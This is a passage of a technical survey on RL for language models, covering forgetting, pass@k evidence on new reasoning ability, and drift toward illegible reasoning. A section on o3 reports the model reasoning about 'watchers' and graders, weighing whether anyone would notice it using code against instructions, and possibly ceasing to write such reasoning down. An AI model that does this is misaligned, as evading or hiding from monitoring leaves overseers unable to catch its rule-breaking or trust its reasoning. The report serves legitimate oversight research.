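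InstructGPT's performance losses don't show that chat RLHF causes more forgetting than reasoning RL. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so the measured losses include any caused by SFT. The 2025 and 2026 experiments start RL from instruct models, in which any such losses have already occurred. They also test newer models on different benchmarks.

The kind of reward could still affect forgetting. Chat RLHF also trains on fresh responses, so the sampling argument applies to it too. But the theorem assumes a binary reward, under which all correct answers score the same and a model that always succeeds can't raise its reward by changing further. A reward model scores almost every response above or below another, so some further change can nearly always raise the score. By this reasoning, chat RLHF without a penalty would move the model farther from its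 base and might cause more forgetting. None of these experiments tests this prediction by training the same model with each kind of reward and comparing the forgetting.

### Low forgetting and strong optimisation

Low forgetting does not necessarily mean that RL barely trains the model. On Countdown, GRPO taught the larger Llama model far more than SFT did, without lowering its average score on other tasks. In ParityMNIST, the networks that forgot least were trained on the fully correct labels closest to the base model's predictions.

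The equation for the nearest perfect policy shows how this is possible. If the starting model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL(trained‖starting) of about 2.3 nats per response. Accuracy can therefore rise a great deal at a modest distance, provided that the starting model sometimes succeeds.

Low forgetting can also mean that the model learned little from training. Chen and colleagues found that SFT with a tenth of the usual learning rate caused less forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy, even with five times as many epochs. Researchers therefore need to report forgetting together with the gain on the new task. Measured forgetting also depends on which old tasks they test, since a model can keep its score on general knowledge while its writing becomes less varied.

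## Whether reasoning RL solves problems the base model cannot

Reasoning RL raises the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt, but this may reflect greater reliability rather than new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has some ability to solve it. To distinguish the two, researchers give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once.

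### Counting problems solved in k attempts

The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Drawing exactly k responses per problem gives a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 responses are correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. This estimate has the right average value. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, is too low on average.

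A model can lead at k = 1 and trail at large k. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of them 5 per cent of the time, while the RL model solves eight of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 100% | 80% |

Most users would prefer the RL model, even though it solves no problems that the base model cannot solve, and it can no longer solve two that the base model can.

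### Where base models overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-Zero versions that other groups had released, including the DAPO model. The comparison used up to 1,024 responses per problem on six sets of mathematics problems.

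The RL models scored higher at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the RL model at k = 128. Programming and visual problems gave similar curves, although the RL runs there started from instruction-tuned models.

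The RL models solved mostly the same problems as the models they were trained from. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting checkpoint solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting checkpoint had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms. These are some of the results on 821 competition problems held out from training:

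| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Two of the algorithms in the table matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256, and on MATH500 all six did. These runs better support the claim that RL adds few newly solvable problems than the claim that it always removes some. However, the longer GRPO run solved about 43 fewer problems at step 450 than the base model did.

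In a further GRPO run, a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

### Perplexity under the base model

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model could have written the RL model's reasoning. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 responses each from Qwen2.5-7B and its RL version. The base model's perplexity on the RL responses was at the low end of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the RL model's reasoning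 paths were already in the base model's distribution.

Two problems are a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide the tokens that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001, while the RL model is almost certain of them. Those ten tokens make the response 10³⁰ times less probable under the base model but raise its perplexity by only 7 per cent. In the token-swapping experiments on Qwen models, changes at a few per cent of positions accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, so the average could be low even if RL changed the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct.

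Unlike RL, distillation led to a higher pass@k than the base model's at every k, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns the model learned from DeepSeek-R1, whereas RL trains a model only on its own responses.

### ProRL, the main contrary case

One objection is that these RL runs were too short and too narrow to show what RL can do. NVIDIA's ProRL is the best-known attempt at a longer run. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the resulting model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, was trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

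ProRL kept a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. As the model moved away from the reference policy, the penalty grew until it could dominate the training objective and stall progress. The developers therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training, and restarted the optimiser. Each reset returns the KL to zero, so the penalty limits how far the model moves between resets but not its total distance from the starting checkpoint.

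Training took eight successive runs. The developers used resets when scores stalled or fell, and changed other settings between runs. In the third run, for instance, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so they added a penalty for responses that did not end properly. Overall, pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

The original ProRL paper, also from 2025, reported that the trained model solved some tasks on which the starting checkpoint failed however many attempts it got. It also found that the model's reasoning shared less of its phrasing with a large public text corpus after prolonged RL, which the developers took as a sign of novel reasoning. But a model can put a familiar argument into unfamiliar words, so this measure is weak evidence of ability without a separate test of what the model can solve.

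ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so its comparison shows what RL added to an existing reasoning model, not to a base model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, repeated the comparison with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 16,384 per puzzle. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. Many of its apparent discoveries turned out to be within the starting checkpoint's reach:

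| Task | Attempts | Starting checkpoint | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The starting checkpoint caught up with ProRL on nine puzzle tasks. ProRL stayed ahead on three others, including a planning puzzle called boxnet, at the largest number of attempts tried.

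Wu and colleagues compared a later version of ProRL with its starting checkpoint on 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. ProRL gained 48 questions that the checkpoint had not solved and lost 175 that it had. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Larger models lost far fewer questions, but losses outnumbered gains in every model tested. One 14-billion-parameter model, for example, gained 8 questions and lost 23.

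ProRL provides evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems its base model cannot, but only on a few, mostly non-mathematical tasks. It does not support the idea that longer training steadily expands the set of problems a model can solve.

### What "never solved" means

A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no correct answer is strictly out of its reach. Whether a problem counts as unsolved depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves it with probability s, then n attempts include at least one success with probability

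1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a base model fails a problem n times in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on s, its chance of solving the problem on a single attempt, is about 3/n. The limit is 1.2 per cent after 256 failures and 0.04 per cent after 8,192. A base model that fails 256 times in a row might therefore still solve the problem once in a hundred attempts.

Failure on a single attempt (k = 1) is weak evidence that the base model cannot solve a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took its most probable token, and got right after RL. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent.

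Chance can also make two identical models look different. Suppose both solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts. There is a 23 per cent chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. Some of ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses could have arisen this way. But chance would produce gains and losses in roughly equal numbers, so it cannot explain why there were so many more losses.

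The problem is worse in expensive tests, where each model gets only a few attempts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) selected software tasks that the starting model failed in every attempt and the RL model passed at least once. This selection is useful for studying how the two models work differently, which was its purpose, but it is weaker evidence of new ability. If two models each solve a task 10 per cent of the time and get five attempts, the task has a 24 per cent chance of being selected.

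### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More attempts make rare abilities easier to detect, but they also make a lucky guess more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME 2024 problems without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right, which left 18 of 30. The pass@k curves of the base and RL models still crossed on the remaining problems. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one response with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model had one for 23 of 25.

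Even careful readers can miss errors in reasoning that reaches the right answer. Yue and colleagues print two base-model responses as examples of correct reasoning. One of them, to a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and sweets, ends with a valid formula and the right answer, 73. But it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel.

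Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), a measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the RL-trained DAPO model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in earlier studies. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data ended.

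The RL model did not lead on every test. The base model solved most of the easier problems in MATH500 and AMC23 correctly within a few tries, and RL did not improve results on Minerva. The method also depends on the checker. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgments by hand and found the same pattern whether they required one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. Still, a small model trained on long reasoning might approve solutions in the DAPO model's style more readily than the base model's terser ones.

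Rewarding only correct answers can also improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 10 per cent. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26. Responses with correct reasoning score on average 0.64 above that, and those with flawed reasoning 0.16 below it, so RL makes correct reasoning more common.

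This argument covers reasoning the model already produces, but does not explain how a new kind of reasoning could appear. It also holds only on average. A flawed response that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward, and RL reinforces it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

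Programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing, and the evidence from them is mixed. Yue and colleagues found that the starting checkpoints caught up on these tests too. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another reasoning model that kept its lead on a more recent set of programming problems. So guessing may explain some, but probably not all, of the base models' strength at large k.

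### Tasks on which the base model scores zero

A controlled test of new ability would use problems that the starting model never solves. GRPO has difficulty with such problems because it learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a group of 16 responses will include at least one success about 6 per cent of the time. At one success in 10,000 attempts, this falls to 0.16 per cent.

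Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this limit with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 responses per problem to find the edge of the model's ability. They chose ten problems just inside it and ten just outside, then fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's solutions to those 20 before running GRPO. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the starting models, while the version with the stronger model's solutions raised it by 9.8.

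This result is closer to distillation than to discovery by RL because a teacher contributed, even though it helped with very few problems. The result still suggests that the limit depends partly on what the model gets to learn from. Once the model can sometimes produce a new kind of solution, RL can make it do so reliably.

Rewarding partial success can help a model learn to solve problems it initially fails, without a teacher. In 2025 Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems that includes families on which the starting model fails every time, even over many attempts. They first rewarded programs for the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them. The rate of complete solutions stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent on some families.

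DELTA is stronger evidence of new ability than a few extra solved AIME problems, because the model learns to solve a whole type of problem. The new solutions may still combine steps that the model could already perform separately. Since the problems come from templates, success on them does not show that RL would do the same for mathematics in general.

Partial credit may also have helped ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* describes partial credit for programs and logic puzzles but all-or-nothing rewards for mathematics, and most of the questions that only ProRL solved were outside mathematics. NVIDIA did not test this explanation by comparing training with and without partial credit.

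The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar compromise as the current consensus, in which RL mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's ability.

### RL before and after SFT

The narrowing may also come from the order of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran GRPO directly, SFT alone, or SFT followed by GRPO on GSM8K-style problems.

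Direct RL on a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent, although some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve. It also raised pass@32 substantially. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 also rose, but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL widens the range of problems a base model can solve, and that the earlier SFT causes the narrowing.

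Their explanation is that SFT has already shown the model worked solutions to the same questions, so RL is left to refine them. Without SFT, the model has to find its own solutions during RL. On harder competition problems, direct RL helped less until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RL.

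This result looks different depending on whether RL is compared with the SFT model or the base model. SFT raised pass@32 a great deal and RL then lowered it slightly, so the two stages together still improved on the base model. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct RL and the two-stage pipeline reached similar pass@32, differing more in when the gains came than in their final size. SFT with about 23 different solutions per problem reached a higher pass@32 than either, so SFT does not necessarily narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

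A limit of 32 attempts is also too low to settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues found most of the crossings at larger k. In the token-swapping experiment on AIME, Zhang and colleagues found the RL model 10 points ahead of its base at 16 attempts and level with it at 256. A model can therefore appear to have expanded its range at k = 32 but not with more attempts.

Narrowing also occurs without a separate SFT stage, as in Yue and colleagues' mathematics models, which were all trained with RL directly from the base model (RL-Zero). Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with either SFT or DAPO and gave each model 256 attempts per problem. The SFT model solved at least as many problems as before training on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four and more on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8 per cent of problems with one attempt,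 compared with 36.0 per cent for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts the SFT model solved 66.9 per cent and the DAPO model 55.2 per cent.

One possible explanation for the studies' different results is that Qwen's pretraining data already included many worked solutions, so RL on Qwen would start from much the same position as RL after SFT. Bansal and colleagues controlled their model's pretraining data, but their mix was also rich in mathematics. Testing this explanation would require repeating their experiment on base models pretrained with and without worked solutions, with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem.

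### Diversity in chat RLHF

Chat RLHF has no direct counterpart to pass@k, because no program can check whether a poem is correct. Researchers could set a threshold on a reward model's score and count every response above it as a success. But the more responses they sample, the more likely the highest-scoring one is to exploit an error in the reward model, as in the experiments on overoptimisation. They could also test a chat model on mathematics problems before and after RLHF, but that would measure a side effect of the training.

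*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared the variety of responses from SFT and RLHF models on summarisation and instruction following. Kirk and colleagues drew several responses to each prompt and compared their wording and meaning. The RLHF models' responses were considerably more alike than the SFT models', but the RLHF models also coped better with prompts unlike those in training.

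One reason to expect this loss is that a reward model, unlike a binary reward, almost always scores one good response above another. If two replies were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by only 0.1 points, then with β at 0.05, as in the Reddit experiment, the optimum gives the preferred reply a probability of 88 per cent. Small stylistic preferences can therefore remove much of a chat model's variety, even among replies that would serve the user equally well. Reasoning RL also narrows models in practice, although its binary reward does not require this.

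The variety of a model's wording and the range of problems it can solve can change independently. A model that gives 16 differently worded wrong answers to every problem has varied wording but a pass@16 of zero. Wu and colleagues found reasoning models whose token choices became less certain on average after RL, while their final answers became more alike. Comparing measures of chat diversity with pass@k therefore can't show whether chat RLHF or reasoning RL narrows a model more.

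Variety that seems lost may also still be present in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the sameness of chat models' responses to labellers' preference for familiar-sounding text. It prompts the model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request, without further training.

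## Reasoning text that departs from ordinary language

A model's reasoning text can show how far RL has moved it, regardless of which problems it solves. Some heavily trained reasoning models write passages that mix languages, give ordinary words private meanings or make no sense to readers. A base model would probably write such passages very rarely, so they seem to show that RL has moved the model far. But the best-known illegibility scores for an open model were largely due to a faulty server, and the model with the strangest published reasoning, OpenAI's o3, is closed.

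### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's multilingual training data, which was especially rich in English and Chinese. The reward covered only the answer and the tags around the reasoning. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's writing changed visibly even though most of its stored weights are identical to its base model's.

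DeepSeek changed two things for R1. It began with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, which according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) included R1-Zero's own reasoning after human annotators had corrected it. It also added a language-consistency reward to RL:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

DeepSeek's version of GRPO can magnify small differences in the language reward because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A chain of thought with 950 English words out of 1,000 earns a language reward of 0.95, only 0.05 less than one entirely in English. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and all 16 responses in a group are correct, eight of them entirely in English and eight with a language reward of 0.95. The advantages are then +1 for the first eight and −1 for the others. Without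 the language reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would not change the weights. The language reward can therefore supply the whole training signal on problems the model already solves.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward slightly lowered the performance of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same, but its coding scores fell a little. That model had already learned to imitate R1's more readable reasoning, so the reward might have affected R1-Zero differently. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. The reward probably lowered accuracy at least partly by making the model work in a language it knew less well.

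Language mixing is weak evidence of distance from the base model. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that GRPO pulled reasoning back towards the language that dominated pretraining, and so towards the base model's usual behaviour. It also points out that DeepSeek never measured how far or in which direction R1-Zero's language drifted. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite being trained with a reward for language consistency. Models distilled from R1 mixed languages more than the models they started from, so SFT can pass on language mixing without RL.

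### Odd vocabulary in o3

A comment on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* gives "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of the reasoning o3 learned to write. The released o3 went through both safety training and RL for capabilities, so either could have produced such fragments.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) examines o3 during its capabilities training, before any safety training. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in this period. It later used them more often, and more of those uses referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading it rather than to something in the task. In an excerpt about whether anyone would notice it using code against instructions, the model writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can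 work out the meaning, but this is not how "vantage" is ordinarily used.

Part of this change may reflect a change in subject, because the model also came to reason more about how tests might score it. "Scoreboard" could therefore appear more often, and refer to grading more often, without acquiring a new meaning. This doesn't explain all of the odd vocabulary, though. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast interview with Schoen, words such as "marinade", "gloom" and "vantage" also became much more common during capabilities training. Their use grew even faster on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on tests of alignment, and they never settled into fixed meanings.

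Similar passages occur in the reasoning of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints some that the testing organisation METR found, including the line "Ear illusions." Neither the word counts nor these excerpts show what share of the models' reasoning is unreadable.

### Illegibility from a faulty server

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose tried to measure how often reasoning models produce illegible chains of thought. In one experiment, R1 answered 100 GPQA questions three times each without seeing the answer choices. One response included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility. The mean score was 4.3, and Jose reported that 29.4 per cent scored above 7.

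Jose had used a copy of R1 hosted by an outside company. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and another host, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring above 5 | many | none |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Both hosts appear to have served R1 at the same 8-bit precision. On the questions where Jose's responses had a mean illegibility of 7 or more, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of the second host's. R1 evidently did not need the gibberish to solve these questions, and a badly configured server is the most likely explanation for most of it.

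Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, but added that illegible reasoning might still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more. In his paper, removing the illegible passages lowered accuracy, which supports this possibility, but faulty hosting could have affected that test too. He also reported feedback that the judge had given high illegibility scores to some text that was only hard to follow. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar problems with model judges and difficulty reproducing OpenAI-style illegibility in open models.

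Another approach is to test whether a reader can use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the task. Of the 12 reasoning models tested, the highest-performing ranked among the least legible. Their language may be harder to follow, but a weaker model can also fail because the reasoning skips steps or uses difficult mathematics in ordinary English.

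### Why an answer-only reward leaves the wording free

RL that rewards only the final answer changes wording as a side effect. In the earlier GRPO example, each correct response had an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If an odd phrase happens to occur in three correct responses and one wrong one, their advantages add up to +2, so the phrase becomes more likely even if it contributed nothing to the answers.

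In other groups the phrase happens to appear in lower-scoring responses, so training makes it less likely, and over many groups the increases and decreases roughly cancel. But the reward does nothing to restore ordinary English, so chance changes can accumulate. If an odd phrase helps the model reach the answer, its probability rises more steadily. The LessWrong commenter favours chance as the explanation for o3's wording, arguing that repeating a word several times in a row is hardly efficient.

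A KL penalty could pull the wording back toward the base model's. DeepSeek used one to train R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training, so the reference also drifted away from the base model.

Chat RLHF scores the text that people read. A labeller who can't follow a reply will probably prefer another one, and the reward model learns that preference. Even so, optimising too hard against a reward model can produce nonsense that scores well, and text meant for users can acquire a private style. Sullivan and Koller cite complaints about "Claudish", the clipped wording of Anthropic's Claude models. Their example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

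Preference rewards directly influence hidden reasoning only when they are applied to it. In R1's second round of RL, the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, while the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning.

### What Sullivan and Koller prove

Sullivan and Koller formalised the argument about answer-only rewards in an October 2026 preprint. They define language drift as KL(human‖trained), averaged over prompts, where "human" is an idealised distribution of the reasoning and answers people would write. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the proofs require only that it exists and gives every possible text nonzero probability.

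An SFT run is modeled as a series of checkpoints whose average loss on the target distribution never rises, and a reasoning RL run as a series whose average reward never falls. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Neither model includes the sampling, gradients or step sizes of real training.

Drift provably has no upper limit under RL. The proof constructs models that come ever closer to always writing the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the best answer. Their reward is never below the starting model's, so each of them is a permitted result of training. Drift under SFT is limited because the loss can't rise above its starting value, so the model must keep giving some probability to everything in the target distribution, which by assumption includes everything people might write.

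This contrast is less useful in practice. The RL proof shows what the reward allows but, as Sullivan and Koller agree, not where training actually leads. The SFT limit is finite but may be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio, across all possible texts, of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the SFT data. The theorem would also hold for SFT on another model's gibberish.

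A third theorem proves that any limit on drift also limits the reward. Sullivan and Koller's measure also counts greater accuracy as drift, so the theorem doesn't support their suggestion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. A model that writes the same correct solutions as people, in the same proportions, but is right 99 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats. At 99.99 per cent the drift is 0.60 nats, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear, even though every line of the model's reasoning could still be something a person would write.

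They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on a problem most people get wrong and still reached the right answer, that would mean the words had changed their meaning. But the model could instead write the rare human reasoning that leads to the right answer.

KL(human‖trained) is also insensitive to occasional gibberish. If a model writes like a person nine times out of ten and writes gibberish the rest of the time, KL(human‖trained) is only about 0.1 nats. KL(trained‖human) would be about 23 nats if people had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of writing the gibberish.

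### What they observe

For the experiments, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, with either SFT or DAPO and five random seeds for each. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points. Three small instruct models then guessed the answer that the trained model had given, from the partial reasoning alone and without seeing the question. In the last two columns, a negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after SFT:

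| Model | Base accuracy | After RL | After SFT | Legibility, RL minus SFT | The same at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The base accuracies include cases where the model gave the right answer and then made up a new question. During training only the last answer counted, and by that rule Qwen started at 20 per cent. About two thirds of its gain could therefore come from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to get better at solving the problems, and they were the only models whose reasoning was less legible after RL than after SFT. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

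Three models and one dataset are weak evidence for that conclusion, since Qwen was also by far the most accurate. The pass@k experiments showed that low accuracy on a single attempt does not mean a task requires new behaviour. The researchers did not score the base models' reasoning, so the results do not show that RL made reasoning less legible. SFT may instead have made it more legible by teaching the models the dataset's short worked solutions.

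The printed RL examples are clumsy but readable. In one, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30 per cent discount. The Llama model writes that the dog costs $100, subtracts $30, and correctly answers that the grooming costs $70. Other examples restate each quantity in a full sentence. This wordiness alone could lower the score, because reasoning cut off halfway would contain less of the calculation.

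Llama and Gemma models from different RL runs also followed one another's reasoning less well than models from different SFT runs did. Each RL run may drift in its own direction, but the difference could also arise because the SFT runs all imitated the same solutions, which would make their models resemble one another.

### Measuring drift from the base model

The most direct test would use the base model to compute the probability of each token in the trained model's reasoning. As with perplexity, averaging over tokens can obscure a few very unlikely words. The test can also miss a word used with a new meaning, such as "watchers", because the word still fits easily into an English sentence. Even an obvious loop may receive a high probability, because after several repetitions of "disclaim" a base model will predict another.

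Word counts can detect the loop but can miss other unusual word use. OpenAI looked for words whose frequency in o3's reasoning differed extremely from their frequency in web text. Terms such as "disclaim" and "illusions" were relatively easy to spot, while "watchers" and "scoreboard" took extensive reading to find. Some outliers are also normal vocabulary for a technical subject.

A person or a model judge can assess whether a passage makes sense, but may mistake an unfamiliar subject for unclear language. In the repeat of Jose's experiment, GPT-4o marked down one response partly for its chemical notation. A judge can also approve a sentence about "watchers" without realising that it refers to the grader. A legibility score measures distance from the base model only if researchers score the base model's answers to the same questions in the same way.

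### Recipes, length and SFT data

These problems leave open the possibility that strange reasoning comes from particular training recipes, or from how a company serves a model, rather than from reasoning RL in general. R1 supports the serving explanation, since its worst gibberish largely disappeared with a different host. But R1's readability is weak evidence about answer-only RL, because DeepSeek used both SFT and an extra reward to make its reasoning readable. R1-Zero is the better test, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes its poor readability without measuring how common it was.

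Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an illegible passage. If every 1,000 tokens had a 2 per cent chance of containing one, a 300-token chat reply would contain one about 0.6 per cent of the time, and a 20,000-token chain of thought 33 per cent of the time. As with KL, researchers therefore need to report the rate per token as well as per response.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an opinion post without data, treats unreadable reasoning as a sign that strong RL does more than select among the kinds of writer a model learned to imitate in pretraining. R1-Zero's language mixing does not require that explanation, because its base model had learned from both English and Chinese text. The changing vocabulary in o3 fits the explanation better, but RL could have produced a similar result by reinforcing, by chance, words the base model already used.

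### Closed models

Outsiders can't settle the question for o3, because OpenAI has published neither its base model nor its full reasoning. They can't calculate how likely the base model was to write "vantage" in a given sentence, or count the illegible passages in ordinary use. The published excerpts come from a few tests. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that found illegible text in the hidden reasoning of commercial models, but the base models for those aren't public either.

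Readable reasoning from a closed model is just as hard to interpret. The model may never have drifted, or its developer may have trained it on readable reasoning or rewarded it for writing clearly. Later training can also change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its decisions. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of o3's responses that discussed oversight or grading fell from 54.9 per cent before safety training to 2.7 per cent in the released model. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about these things or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

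## RL's share of training compute, from InstructGPT to the reasoning models of 2026

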